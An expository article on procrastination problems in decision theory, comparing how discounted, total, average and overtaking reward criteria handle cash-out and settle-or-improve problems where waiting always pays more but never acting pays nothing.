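# Procrastination problems: what discounted, total, average and overtaking criteria say when waiting always pays

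## What is a procrastination problem?

A procrastination problem is a choice about when to act, in which acting later always brings a larger reward but never acting brings none. Such problems arise in ethics, in the mathematics of sequential decisions and in the theory of idealised artificial agents. Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reprints an example that the philosopher John Pollock gave in 1983. A fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine improves for ever, and Pollock asks when to drink a bottle of it.

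Whatever day the owner picks to drink the wine, it would have been better the day after. But an owner who keeps waiting for this reason never drinks it, and does worse than one who drank it on the first evening. The problem arises only when the future has no last day, because an owner who knew the date of their own death would do best to drink the wine on that day.

Other puzzles share part of this structure. Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, calls cases where every option has a better one "Ever Better Situations", and gives the example of a genie who grants any degree of well-being the chooser names. The chooser picks once from infinitely many options, while the owner of the wine has only two options each day, to drink or to wait, but has endlessly many days. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinity in ethics* (2001), by Peter Vallentyne, treats the two kinds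 of case separately because of this difference. When the choice is spread over time, the owner can end up with nothing without ever deciding to forgo the wine, by putting it off each day.

### The cash-out problem

We can turn the wine example into a mathematical problem by attaching a number to each day. In the cash-out problem, time runs through the dates n = 1, 2, 3, .... At each date, the agent either waits and receives 0, or cashes out and receives r(n). The agent can cash out only once and receives nothing afterwards. The payment r(n) rises with n, and we consider three versions because how it rises matters.

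The main version has r(n) = 1 − 1/n. The payments are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and they approach 1 without reaching it. Hutter (2006) uses this version in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, with the payment written as (k − 1)/k. Waiting from date n to date n + 1 adds 1/(n(n + 1)) to the payment. This gain shrinks quickly but is never zero. It is 1/6 at date 2, 1/110 at date 10 and about one ten-thousandth at date 100.

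In Vallentyne's version, r(n) = n. The agent can take one unit now or postpone, then take two units or postpone, and so on. Each wait adds one unit, and the payments have no upper limit. Vallentyne stipulates that the payments already include any appropriate discount for delay, and that the agent need not be immortal, since a replacement can take over whenever an agent dies.

In the remaining version, r(n) = g^n, where g is a fixed number greater than 1. With g = 2, the payments are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Each wait multiplies the payment by g, whereas under r(n) = n the proportional gain shrinks, from 100 per cent when the payment goes from 1 to 2 to one per cent when it goes from 100 to 101. Growth at a constant rate is the natural test for a method that discounts future rewards at a constant rate.

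### States, policies and payoff streams

We can treat such problems exactly by describing them as Markov decision processes. In these models, the agent's current situation (the state) and what it does there (the action) determine the number it receives for that period (the reward) and the probability of moving to each possible next state. The cash-out problem has a state "still waiting at date n" for each n, and a state "already cashed out".

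A policy specifies the agent's action at every date, given what has happened so far. A policy is stationary if the action depends only on the current state. Following a policy yields a payoff stream, the sequence of rewards period by period.

In the cash-out problem the state includes the date, so all that matters about a policy is the first date on which the agent cashes out. The policies therefore reduce to cashing out at date 1, at date 2, at date 3, and so on, or never cashing out. In the main version, cashing out at date 1 and never cashing out both yield 0, and cashing out at any later date yields more.

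### The settle-or-improve problem

In the other standard example, the agent can collect a reward repeatedly. It starts at level 1. At level i it can settle, which gives a reward of 1 − 1/i for that period and leaves it at level i, or improve, which gives 0 and moves it to level i + 1. The agent is like a worker who can either draw the wage of their current grade or spend the period training, unpaid, for a slightly better-paid one. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) takes the example from Martin Puterman's 1994 textbook.

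The state here is the level alone, not the date. A stationary policy that settles at level 3 settles there forever, because the agent is in the same state next period and makes the same choice. "Acting at n = 3" therefore means improving at levels 1 and 2 and then settling at level 3 forever. "Never acting" means always improving.

| Policy | Cash-out, r(n) = 1 − 1/n | Settle-or-improve |
|---|---|---|
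| Act at n = 3 | 0, 0, 2/3, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, 2/3, … |
| Act at n = 4 | 0, 0, 0, 3/4, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 3/4, 3/4, 3/4, … |
| Never act | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, … |

With r(n) = n, the single payments in the cash-out column would be 3 and 4, and with r(n) = 2^n, they would be 8 and 16. The row for never acting is all zeros in every version.

In cashing out, the agent gets only one reward, so waiting from date 3 to date 4 replaces a reward of 2/3 with one of 3/4. In settle-or-improve, the same delay loses the agent 2/3 at date 3 but adds 1/12 to its reward in every later period.

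Settle-or-improve also has policies with no counterpart in the cash-out problem, because settling is not final. An agent could settle twice at level 2, then improve, then settle at level 3 forever, which yields 0, 1/2, 1/2, 0, 2/3, 2/3, and so on. That policy is not stationary, because the agent acts differently at level 2 at different times and so has to keep count.

### Why "later is better" does not make "never" best

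The payments in the main cash-out problem are 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on. This set has no maximum (a member at least as large as all the others) because every payment is followed by a larger one. It does have a supremum, the smallest number that no member exceeds, which is 1. Unlike a maximum, a supremum may be impossible for the agent to obtain. An agent that acts at date 100 gets within one hundredth of 1, and an agent that acts at date 1,000 gets within one thousandth, but no date pays 1. In the versions with r(n) = n and r(n) = g^n, the payments grow without bound, so there is no finite supremum.

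The lecture *Infinite Horizon Average Cost MDPs* illustrates the point with a close variant of settle-or-improve in which settling is irrevocable. It compares the problem to minimising e^−x, which gets arbitrarily close to 0 as x grows but never reaches it.

Choosing the stopping date at random does not help in the main version. *Stopping Rule Problems* allows rules under which the agent stops with some probability at each date. The expected return of such a rule is the sum of the returns from each date, each multiplied by the probability of stopping then. In the cash-out problem every payment is below 1, so the expected return is also below 1.

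The same sum has a further term for the case in which the agent never stops, which has its own return. In a procrastination problem that return is 0, so never stopping ties with stopping at date 1 as the worst policy. Stopping at date 2 is better than either, stopping at date 3 is better still, and so on without end. It doesn't follow that never stopping is best, because "later is better" only compares one date with another. Never stopping is not the last date in the sequence, and its payoff is a separate part of the problem's description.

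Xia and colleagues describe this drop precisely by defining a distance between stationary policies. Two policies are close if they agree on a long run of early levels. Each level at which they differ adds to the distance, and with one of the suggested settings, a difference at level i adds 0.1 to the power i. The policy that settles at level 3 and improves everywhere else differs from never settling at only one level, so it is 0.001 away from never settling, and it ends up earning 2/3 per period. The policy that settles only at level 10 is one ten-billionth away and ends up earning 9/10 per period. As policies like these get closer to never settling, their eventual earnings per period approach 1, but never settling earns 0.

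The authors also prove that a best stationary policy must exist if the space of policies is compact and the value of a policy is continuous. Compactness means roughly that any endless sequence of policies contains a subsequence that converges to some policy in the space. Continuity means that policies close enough together have values as close as one likes. In settle-or-improve, the space of policies is compact, but value is not continuous at the policy of never settling.

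A second example from the same paper shows that the drop causes the problem. The levels and actions are the same, but settling at level i now costs the agent 1/i per period, and improving costs nothing. Settling later is again always better, but this time never settling is best, because the cost of settling falls towards 0 as the agent waits and never settling costs 0. Whether never settling is the best policy or the worst therefore depends on whether its payoff matches the value that the payoffs approach as settling is delayed, and comparing one date with the next can't determine this.

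### Four criteria and three ways to fail

Comparing whole payoff streams, such as 2/3 for ever from date 3 and 3/4 for ever from date 4, requires a criterion, which is a rule for ranking streams and therefore the policies that yield them. Discounted reward gives each reward a weight that shrinks with every period of delay, then adds up the weighted rewards. Total reward is the unweighted sum. Average reward is the reward per period over a stretch of time that grows without limit. The overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if, from some date on, its running total is ahead by at least some fixed positive amount.

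Any of these criteria might fail to help an agent decide when to act, and they can fail in different ways. One possibility is that the criterion has no best policy. Ranking the cash-out policies by the payment they bring gives a sensible order, with date 100 above date 99 and never acting at the bottom, but no policy is at the top because a later date always pays more. An agent who uses this ranking can still tell that never acting is a mistake, and can work out how little it gives up by acting at date 1,000 rather than later.

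A different problem arises when the criterion ranks never acting equal to good policies. There may then be many best policies, including never acting, and the criterion gives the agent no reason to prefer acting to waiting for ever. Long-run averages can have this problem. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, a work on idealised learning agents, considers policies that do anything for the first k periods and act optimally from then on. Where the long-run average exists, it is the same for all of these policies, because changing finitely many terms does not affect an infinite average.

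The remaining kind of failure comes from how someone gets from a criterion to a choice, for example by finding the best policy for a finite lifetime and letting the lifetime grow. Hutter describes an agent that lives for m periods and wants as much reward as possible. In the main cash-out problem, it should wait until date m and collect 1 − 1/m. At date 10, it should wait if its lifetime is longer than ten periods, and the same is true of every other date. As m grows, the best policies therefore approach a policy of always waiting. An agent with an endless lifetime that follows this policy earns nothing, although it could have had a reward as close to 1 as it liked.

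Deciding one date at a time has the same result in Vallentyne's version. An agent that looks for the most value still obtainable at each date will always postpone, so it will never produce any. In both cases the ranking of whole policies is sound, and never acting ranks last. The agent still ends up never acting because it applies the ranking in a way that seemed reasonable.

The agent in a procrastination problem need not be weak-willed. Someone who puts off a tax return usually thinks that it would be better to start today, and fails to do what they think best. The agent, by contrast, can be in what Tucker calls a transparent situation, where it knows exactly what its options are and how they rank. It feels no temptation and takes no pleasure in waiting for its own sake. It believes, correctly every time, that cashing out tomorrow would pay more than cashing out today, though philosophers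 can still ask whether that is enough to make each further wait rational. Hutter's remark that "immortal agents are lazy" accurately describes only how such an agent behaves.

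## Does discounting make the agent act?

Discounting gives a reward less weight the later it arrives. An agent with discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, gives full weight to a reward at date 1, multiplies a reward at date 2 by γ and a reward at date 3 by γ², and so on. A reward at date n therefore has weight γ^(n − 1). The discounted value of a payoff stream r₁, r₂, r₃, … is the sum of the weighted rewards:

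r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

If the rewards depend on chance, the discounted value is the expected value of this sum. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) uses this definition. With γ = 0.9, a reward at date 10 has a weight of about 0.39, and one at date 50 less than 0.006. The weights shrink so fast that the sum is finite whenever the rewards are bounded.

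In the cash-out problem, at most one reward is nonzero, so cashing out at date n has the discounted value γ^(n − 1) × r(n). Waiting increases the payment but also discounts it more, and the agent cashes out when the extra discounting outweighs the increase.

### The stopping date in the two standard examples

Suppose that the agent has reached date n in the main version, where r(n) = 1 − 1/n. It can take the payment now, or wait one period and take the next payment, which it multiplies by γ. Cashing out now is at least as good if

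1 − 1/n ≥ γ(1 − 1/(n + 1)).

The left side equals (n − 1)/n and the right side equals γn/(n + 1). Multiplying both by n(n + 1) gives n² − 1 ≥ γn². This rearranges to n²(1 − γ) ≥ 1, or

n ≥ 1/√(1 − γ).

The agent should cash out at the first date that satisfies this condition. With γ = 0.9 the right side is about 3.16, so the agent cashes out at date 4, where the discounted value is 0.547, compared with 0.540 at date 3 and 0.525 at date 5. With γ = 0.99 the right side is exactly 10, and dates 10 and 11 tie at about 0.822. With γ = 0.9999 the agent waits until date 100, which ties with date 101.

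This calculation compares each date only with the next. Without discounting, an agent that reasons this way waits forever. With discounting, the comparison is reliable because once the condition holds, it holds at every later date. The discounted payment rises up to the threshold and falls afterwards, so no later date can make up the loss from waiting.

*Monotone Stopping Rule Problems*, a companion chapter to *Stopping Rule Problems*, gives conditions under which such a one-stage look-ahead rule is optimal. If there is a last date, it is enough that once the rule calls for stopping, it calls for stopping at every later date. Without a last date, the proof needs further conditions, one of which links the return from never stopping to the returns from stopping very late. The chapter mentions two examples in which an agent that follows the rule never stops and receives nothing, which makes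 the rule the worst one available. The rule fails in the same way in the undiscounted cash-out problem, because the payments approach 1 as the date gets later but never acting pays 0. Discounting removes this gap because the discounted payments approach 0, which is also the value of never acting.

Settle-or-improve has the same threshold as the cash-out problem. An agent that settles for good at level i receives 1 − 1/i in every period, which has a discounted value of (1 − 1/i)/(1 − γ). If it improves once and then settles for good, the value is γ(1 − 1/(i + 1))/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) cancels when we compare the two values, which leaves the cash-out inequality with i in place of n.

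With γ = 0.9, the agent settles at level 4. One extra unit of reward in every later period is worth γ/(1 − γ) = 9 units now. At level 3, improving means giving up 2/3 now to add 1/12 to every later reward. That addition is worth 9/12 now, so the agent improves. At level 4, it would give up 3/4 for a gain worth only 9/20, so it stops improving.

### How fast the payments grow

The same comparison works for any schedule of payments. The agent does better by waiting one more period as long as the payment grows by more than (1 − γ)/γ of its current size. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, point out that we can interpret this quantity as an interest rate. For γ = 0.9 it is about 11.1 per cent per period. In the main version the payment grows by 12.5 per cent from date 3 to date 4 but only 6.7 per cent from date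 4 to date 5, so the agent stops at date 4.

With r(n) = n, the agent stops once n ≥ γ(n + 1), that is, once

n ≥ γ/(1 − γ).

For γ = 0.9 this gives date 9, tied with date 10. The payments grow without limit, but their proportional growth eventually falls below any fixed interest rate.

If r(n) = g^n, the reward grows at a constant rate. At date n the agent compares g^n from cashing out now with γg^(n + 1) from waiting one more date. Dividing both by g^n leaves 1 and γg, so the comparison is the same at every date. If γg is less than 1, the agent should cash out at date 1. If γg equals 1, all dates are equally good. If γg is greater than 1, waiting another date is always better, since the discounted value of cashing out at date n is g(γg)^(n − 1), which increases without limit. In that case no date is best, but never cashing out is still the worst policy because it is worth 0.

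| Discount factor | r(n) = 1 − 1/n, and settle-or-improve | r(n) = n | r(n) = 1.05^n | r(n) = 2^n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | 9 or 10 | 1 | no best date |
| 0.99 | 10 or 11 | 99 or 100 | no best date | no best date |
| 0.9999 | 100 or 101 | 9,999 or 10,000 | no best date | no best date |

Payments can also grow just fast enough to cancel the discount. Hordijk and Tijms (1972) constructed such a case in *A Counterexample in Discounted Dynamic Programming*. Their version uses costs. In the equivalent version with rewards, an agent in state i can either move to state i + 1 and receive nothing, or stop and collect (1 − 1/i)/γ^i. With γ = 0.9, the payment is about 0.62 in state 2, 2.58 in state 10 and 37,000 in state 100. An agent that starts in state 1 reaches state n at date n, when rewards have weight γ^(n − 1), so stopping there has a discounted value of (1 − 1/n)/γ. These values are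 the undiscounted payments of the main cash-out problem multiplied by 1/γ. Their supremum is 1/γ, and no stopping date attains it.

Mathematicians already knew that bounded costs guarantee an optimal stationary rule. They also had an example, due to Derman, with unbounded costs and no optimal deterministic stationary rule. But in Derman's example, a randomised rule whose probabilities change over time is optimal, because its expected cost is minus infinity. Hordijk and Tijms gave an example with no optimal rule of any kind. Randomising does not help in their example because, as in the main cash-out problem, every payment has a discounted value below the supremum.

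The cancellation works only if the payments match the agent's discount factor exactly. If an agent with γ = 0.89 faces the payments designed for γ = 0.9, it effectively discounts the main version by 0.89/0.9 per period and stops at date 10. For an agent with γ = 0.91, the discounted payments grow without limit.

### Discount factors close to 1

An agent unsure which γ to use might look for a policy that is optimal for every γ sufficiently close to 1. Such a policy is called Blackwell optimal, after David Blackwell, who introduced the idea in 1962.

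The main cash-out problem has no Blackwell-optimal policy. If the agent plans to act at date N, waiting one more period is better for every γ above 1 − 1/N². Acting at date 100 stops being optimal once γ passes 0.9999, and acting at date 1,000 once γ passes 0.999999. The optimal date goes to infinity as γ approaches 1, so no fixed date stays optimal. Never acting is not Blackwell-optimal either, because it is worth 0 for every γ and acting at date 2 is worth more. Settle-or-improve also has no Blackwell-optimal policy.

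A problem with finitely many states and actions always has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline a proof. The discounted value of any stationary policy in such a problem is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is then also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Since there are finitely many deterministic stationary policies, their ranking changes at only finitely many values of γ. Above the largest of these values the ranking is fixed, so a policy that is optimal there stays optimal as γ approaches 1.

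We can see which step fails in the cash-out problem. Acting at date 3 becomes better than acting at date 2 when γ exceeds 3/4. Acting at date 4 becomes better than acting at date 3 when γ exceeds 8/9, and the next thresholds are 15/16 and 24/25. Each pair of policies changes order only once, but there are infinitely many pairs, and their thresholds get arbitrarily close to 1, so there is no largest threshold.

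Capping the levels restores a Blackwell-optimal policy. If settle-or-improve had only 100 levels, improving to level 100 and settling there would be optimal for every γ above 1 − 1/99², or about 0.9999. But as the cap rises, this policy settles later and later, without limit, so we can't use the capped problems to decide when to settle if there is no cap.

A finite problem can need a discount factor much closer to 1 than this example does. With L levels, 1/(1 − γ) has to exceed (L − 1)². Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, cite problems with random transitions in which 1/(1 − γ) has to be on the order of 2^(n/3), where n is the number of states. They bound how close to 1 the discount factor must be in terms of the number of states, the size of the rewards and the denominators of the transition probabilities.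 So even when a Blackwell-optimal policy exists, someone who picks a discount factor such as 0.99 because it seems close to 1 may get a policy far from it.

Blackwell optimality is useful when an agent should succeed as often as possible and, as a second priority, succeed quickly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies it to training models to give accurate, short answers. Between equally successful policies, discounting favours the one that succeeds sooner, but if γ is too low, a shorter policy that succeeds less often may score higher. A Blackwell-optimal policy is the shortest of the most successful policies. This approach can't select a policy in a procrastination problem, because for every policy there is another that eventually obtains more.

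### Risk as a discount

An agent can care equally about all dates and still behave as if it discounted. Suppose it has a probability h of losing everything in each period of waiting. It reaches date n with probability (1 − h)^(n − 1), so the expected payment from planning to cash out at date n is (1 − h)^(n − 1) × r(n), which is the discounted value with γ = 1 − h. Dewanto and Gallagher give the general result that if a process has a constant probability 1 − γ of ending in each period, the expected total reward before it ends equals the discounted value of the endless process. In the main version, the agent cashes out at date 4 if the risk is 10 per cent per period, and at date 10 or 11 if it is 1 per cent.

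Suppose a company would sell for βt after t years, where β is a fixed amount, and survives that long with probability e^(−αt). The owner receives nothing if it fails before the sale. The expected payoff from planning to sell at time t is βte^(−αt), which is highest at t = 1/α, so an owner who maximizes expected payoff will sell then if the company survives. People can easily conclude instead that the owner will never sell. The company's value always rises at the same rate β and the risk of failure is always the same α, so the owner seems to face the same decision at every moment. If waiting was right at the start, it would then always be right, and the company would eventually fail unsold. This argument overlooks that the owner has more to lose as the company's value grows.

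The expected proceeds from planning to sell at time t are βte^(−αt). Their rate of change, βe^(−αt)(1 − αt), is positive before t = 1/α and negative afterwards. With α = 0.1, the owner should therefore sell after ten years. The chance that the company lasts that long is about 37 per cent, and the expected proceeds are 3.68β, compared with 3.03β for planning to sell after five years and 2.71β after twenty.

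The decision changes over time because the owner has more to lose as the company grows. Waiting adds value at a rate of β per year, while the expected loss from failure is α times the company's current value, or αβt per year. In year 1 the expected loss is about a tenth of the gain. At year 10 they are equal, and by year 20 the expected loss is twice the gain. An owner whose company survives to year 10 has no reason to abandon the plan, because selling at once is still the best choice when recalculated from that point.

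Frank Ramsey made a similar point about national savings in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving* (1928). He warned that assuming a very low interest rate does not adequately allow for wars and earthquakes, because they destroy principal as well as interest.

The argument that the owner never sells does apply to a company whose value grows at a constant percentage rate. The gain and the expected loss from waiting are then proportional to the company's current value, so the decision is the same at every moment. With a 10 per cent risk of failure and 5 per cent growth, the owner should sell immediately. With 15 per cent growth, a later sale date always has higher expected proceeds. The expected proceeds from planning to sell after 100 years are 148 times the starting value, although the company has only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting that long. An owner who keeps waiting for this reason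 will almost certainly end up with nothing.

### Where the discount factor comes from

When a discounting agent acts depends heavily on γ. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, lists the rates of pure time preference that several economists have adopted. This is the rate at which wellbeing loses value merely because it comes later. Weitzman used 2 per cent a year, Nordhaus 1 per cent and Stern 0.1 per cent. If each date in the main cash-out problem is a year, the agent acts in year 8 at Weitzman's rate, year 11 at Nordhaus's and year 32 at Stern's, although the payments are the same in every case. A critic can fairly object that discounting only replaces the problem of when to act with the problem of choosing γ.

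The force of this objection depends on whether γ describes something real. Dewanto and Gallagher distinguish environments with an inherent notion of discounting from those where the modeller adds an artificial discount factor. An interest rate, inflation, a risk of breakdown or a person's actual impatience can all supply an inherent γ. For example, a 10 per cent risk of losing everything gives an agent a real reason to use γ = 0.9. But Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications people introduce γ only to make a learning algorithm converge or to reduce the variance of its estimates. The agent can't learn when waiting is worthwhile from a stopping date that depends on such a γ. Discounting is even harder to justify in Vallentyne's version of the cash-out problem, because he stipulates that the payments already allow for delay, so applying γ to them would count the delay twice.

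The answer also depends on whether the payments are in money or wellbeing. Ramsey observed that a person who can borrow or lend at a rate r must be equally pleased with £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year. The market therefore gives that person a discount rate for money, whether or not they are impatient. Their discount rate for wellbeing may be quite different. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of the imagination, although he studied its consequences later in the same paper.

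The case for Ramsey's view is impartiality between people who live at different times. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), in *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*, calculate that at a pure time discount rate of 2 per cent, a life that starts in 35 years counts for about half as much as an otherwise identical life that starts now. They see no serious ethical argument for discriminating by date of birth. Greaves adds that anyone who extends the same discounting backwards must regard deaths in the past as worse than deaths now. Discounting only the future avoids this, but then people can foresee regretting their choices later.

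Impartiality has less bearing on someone deciding when to drink their own wine. Ramsey told a Cambridge discussion society in 1925 that the eventual end of all life had a "present value at compound interest" of almost nothing. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, considers whether Ramsey had changed his mind by 1928, but finds Ken-Ichi Akao's alternative explanation entirely convincing: Ramsey was giving his personal discount rate in the talk and discussing the public one in his 1928 paper.

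Defenders of discounting reply that impartiality demands too much of those who come first. If each period in settle-or-improve were a generation, an agent with γ = 0.9999 would leave the first 99 generations with nothing to raise the reward of all later ones. Greaves reports a calculation by Kenneth Arrow in which, under plausible assumptions, a zero rate of pure time preference would require people to save more than two thirds of their income. Some economists answer that Arrow's assumptions understate how much less extra consumption matters to people who are already rich. That answer does not help in settle-or-improve, because the rewards there are already in the units the agent cares about.

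Another defence of discounting is mathematical. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics* (2019) describes Peter Diamond's 1965 result. Suppose we give every endless stream of wellbeing a number, so that similar streams get similar numbers and a stream gets a higher number if some generation does better and none does worse. Then we must discount later generations. But the result depends on what counts as similar, and Greaves notes that a complete ranking can treat all generations equally under a different continuity condition.

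Greaves also reports Dasgupta's 2008 reply that even if the mathematics forces us to discount, an arbitrarily small rate is enough. Greaves gives the example of 10^−100 per cent a year. In the main cash-out problem, a rate that small produces a best date about 10^51 years from now. So if we argue only that some positive rate is necessary, we ensure that a best date exists but hardly limit how far away it can be.

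Risk can justify discounting later wellbeing without treating it as less valuable. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that when a person lives cannot affect the value of their happiness, but allowed that later people's existence, and our effects on them, are less certain. Chichilnisky and colleagues develop this into "extinction discounting". They count each generation's wellbeing equally if that generation exists, but weight it by the probability that humanity survives long enough for it to exist. They treat the risk of extinction, from hazards such as asteroids, supervolcanoes and the gradual brightening of the sun, as beyond human control. The discount factor then depends on estimates of these hazards, so disagreements about it are factual and can be investigated.

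This reply gives a stopping date only if the risk does not fade too quickly. In the main cash-out problem, waiting at date n pays whenever the risk at that date is below 1/n². A constant risk eventually exceeds this threshold, but a risk of 1/(2n²) always stays below it, so an agent facing that risk always gains by waiting and has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving for ever. Chichilnisky and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring extinction to be likely enough that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite. They also require each person's wellbeing to have an upper limit, which rules out r(n) = n and r(n) = g^n if the payments are one person's wellbeing.

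The reply also doesn't apply if the problem contains no risk, as when Vallentyne supposes that a replacement is always ready to take over from an agent who dies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that a chance of extinction justifies discounting, and treats a future without uncertainty as a separate question. If Ramsey is right about that case, γ must equal 1, and the agent has to compare undiscounted rewards.

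## What does total reward say when no payoff is the largest?

If γ equals 1, the discounted value becomes the expected total reward, the expected value of the sum r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …. The value function V gives the supremum, over all policies, of the expected total reward from each state onward.

An infinite sum may have no value. For example, the running total of 1, −1, 1, −1, … alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In our procrastination problems no reward is negative, so the running total never falls, and it either approaches a finite number or grows without limit. Ross (1972), in *Dynamic Programming and Gambling Models*, calls this the positive case. The main cash-out problem is one of Ross's examples, which he credits to Strauch.

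Cashing out at date n in that problem brings a total of 1 − 1/n, so the supremum is 1 and no policy attains it. A policy is ε-optimal if its total is within ε of the supremum, which here means cashing out at some date n ≥ 1/ε. For ε = 0.05, any date from 20 onwards is ε-optimal. Never cashing out is not ε-optimal for any ε below 1, but the standard method for finding a policy leads the agent to choose it.

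### How the Bellman equation leads to endless waiting

The method uses the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, which separates the present decision from everything that follows it. In the cash-out problem the equation is

V(n) = max{r(n), V(n + 1)}.

An agent that cashes out at date n gets r(n) and nothing more. An agent that waits gets 0 now and then faces the same choice at date n + 1. The most it can obtain from date n is therefore the larger of r(n) and the most it can obtain from date n + 1.

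In the main version, V(n) is 1 at every date, because an agent that has not yet cashed out can always wait until the payment is as close to 1 as it likes. These values satisfy the equation, since the larger of 1 − 1/n and 1 is 1.

To turn the value function into a policy, the agent compares the payoff from cashing out with the value of waiting at each date and chooses the action with the larger amount. At date 2, cashing out yields 1/2 and waiting has value 1, so the agent waits. At date 1,000,000, cashing out yields 0.999999 and waiting still has value 1, so it waits then too. Because cashing out always yields less than 1, the agent waits at every date and receives nothing.

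Every number in these comparisons is correct. An agent that waits at date 100 can still get as close to 1 as it likes, but only by cashing out at some later date, and at each later date it makes the same comparison and waits again. The value of 1 for waiting assumes that the agent will follow a good policy from date 101 onwards. This agent won't, so waiting at date 100 brings it 0, and it would have done better to take the 0.99.

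The method works if there is a last date N. Waiting at date N yields 0, so the agent compares 1 − 1/N with 0 and cashes out. Without a last date, the value of waiting never drops.

Ross shows that the same method is safe for an agent that minimises costs, if no cost is negative. Suppose the agent follows the method for n periods and then switches to a nearly optimal policy. The total cost of this plan is close to the minimum. The costs after the switch can't be negative, so the cost of the first n periods alone is no higher than that total. This is true for every n, so an agent that never switches also keeps its total cost close to the minimum.

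With rewards, the combined plan is just as good, but the reward may depend on the agent making the switch. In the main cash-out problem, an agent could wait for 1,000 periods and then switch to a policy of cashing out at once, for a reward above 0.999. An agent that never makes the switch gets none of this reward, because all of it comes afterward.

The Bellman equation also has solutions that are not the true value function. For example, V(n) = 5 at every date satisfies the equation, because the larger of 1 − 1/n and 5 is 5. No agent can get 5, but the equation only requires each date's value to agree with the next, so any constant of at least 1 is a solution. Blackwell proved in 1967 that when no reward is negative, the true value function is the smallest nonnegative solution (Peerzada, 2024, *Positive Dynamic Programming*). In the cash-out problem that solution is 1, but we have already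 seen that an agent with the correct value function waits for ever.

The equation is more useful as a test of a proposed policy. Ross proves that in the positive case, a policy is optimal if and only if its total reward from each state satisfies the equation. Never acting fails this test because its total is 0 from every date, and at date 2 the equation would require 0 to equal the larger of 1/2 and 0. Waiting until date 100 and cashing out at any date from then on also fails, because cashing out at date 100 brings 0.99 and waiting one more period would bring 100/101, or about 0.9901. Every other policy in the main cash-out problem fails too, because none is optimal.

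When the aim is to minimise total cost, a bad policy can pass the test. In another of Ross's examples, an agent can stay where it is for free, or pay 1 to move to a state where everything is free. Staying for ever costs nothing, so it is better than paying. But paying at once still passes the test, because staying for one period and then paying also costs 1.

### Thrifty and equalizing policies

Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage explained this failure in general terms in their 1965 book, *How to Gamble If You Must*. An optimal policy must be thrifty, which means that the agent never gives up any of the value it could still obtain. It must also be equalizing, which means roughly that the agent eventually collects that value. *On the Dubins and Savage Characterization of Optimal Strategies* (Sudderth, 1972) restates their theory within standard probability theory and adds conditions for a policy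 to be ε-optimal, which Dubins and Savage had not considered.

Hordijk (1975), in *Convergent Dynamic Programming*, gives a version for total reward and uses "conserving" to mean thrifty. It covers problems in which every policy's expected total is finite even if we count losses as gains. An action is conserving if its immediate reward plus the expected value of the next state equals the value of the current state. A policy is equalizing if the expected value of the agent's state approaches 0 as time passes. A policy is optimal if and only if it takes only conserving actions and is equalizing.

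Simple accounting shows why. Whatever part of the initial value the agent fails to receive, it either gave up through some action or left uncollected for ever:

total reward = initial value − value given up − value never collected.

In the main cash-out problem, the initial value is 1. Waiting gives up nothing, because the value is still 1 at the next date. Cashing out at date n gives up 1/n.

| Policy | Value given up | Value never collected | Total reward |
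|---|---|---|---|
| Cash out at date 2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Cash out at date 100 | 1/100 | 0 | 99/100 |
| Toss a fair coin at date 2, then cash out if heads and never act if tails | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Never act | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An optimal policy would need a 0 in both middle columns, which no policy can have. The agent gives up nothing only if it never cashes out, and it leaves nothing uncollected only if it is certain to cash out eventually.

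An agent can check thriftiness one action at a time. *Maximizing the probability of attaining a target prior to extinction* (2009) proves that a policy is thrifty exactly when every action taken under it conserves the optimal value. The equalizing condition can't be checked this way, because an agent that plans to cash out at date 51 and one that will never cash out take the same first 50 actions. An agent that picks the larger side of the Bellman equation at each date ensures only that its policy is thrifty. Ross notes that in the positive case such a policy is optimal if the expected value of the agent's state also tends to 0.

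Never acting would be optimal in the main cash-out problem if it paid 1. *Discrete stop-or-go games* (Flesch, Predtetchinski and Sudderth, 2021) studies games with a similar rule, in which a player who never stops receives the highest level that the available payoffs keep approaching. It also gives an example without this benefit. With the signs reversed so that larger is better, stopping pays 1 − 1/n at odd dates and 0 at even dates, and never stopping pays 0. As in the main cash-out problem, the player can get as close to 1 as they like but can't reach it.

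### A small charge for waiting

Some stopping problems have an optimal policy even without discounting. In *Dynamic Programming without Contractivity*, Peng, Stachurski and Yang (2026) consider an agent that incurs a running cost each period it continues and an exit cost when it stops. Their benchmark rule is to stop as soon as the exit cost is no higher than the running cost. If an agent following this rule is certain to stop eventually, and its expected total running cost before stopping has an upper bound that holds for all starting states, then an optimal policy exists and the Bellman equation has only one bounded nonnegative solution.

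We can put the main cash-out problem in this form by treating the payoff's shortfall from 1 as the exit cost. Stopping at date n then costs 1/n, and waiting costs 0. The benchmark rule never stops, because 1/n never reaches 0, so the theorem does not apply.

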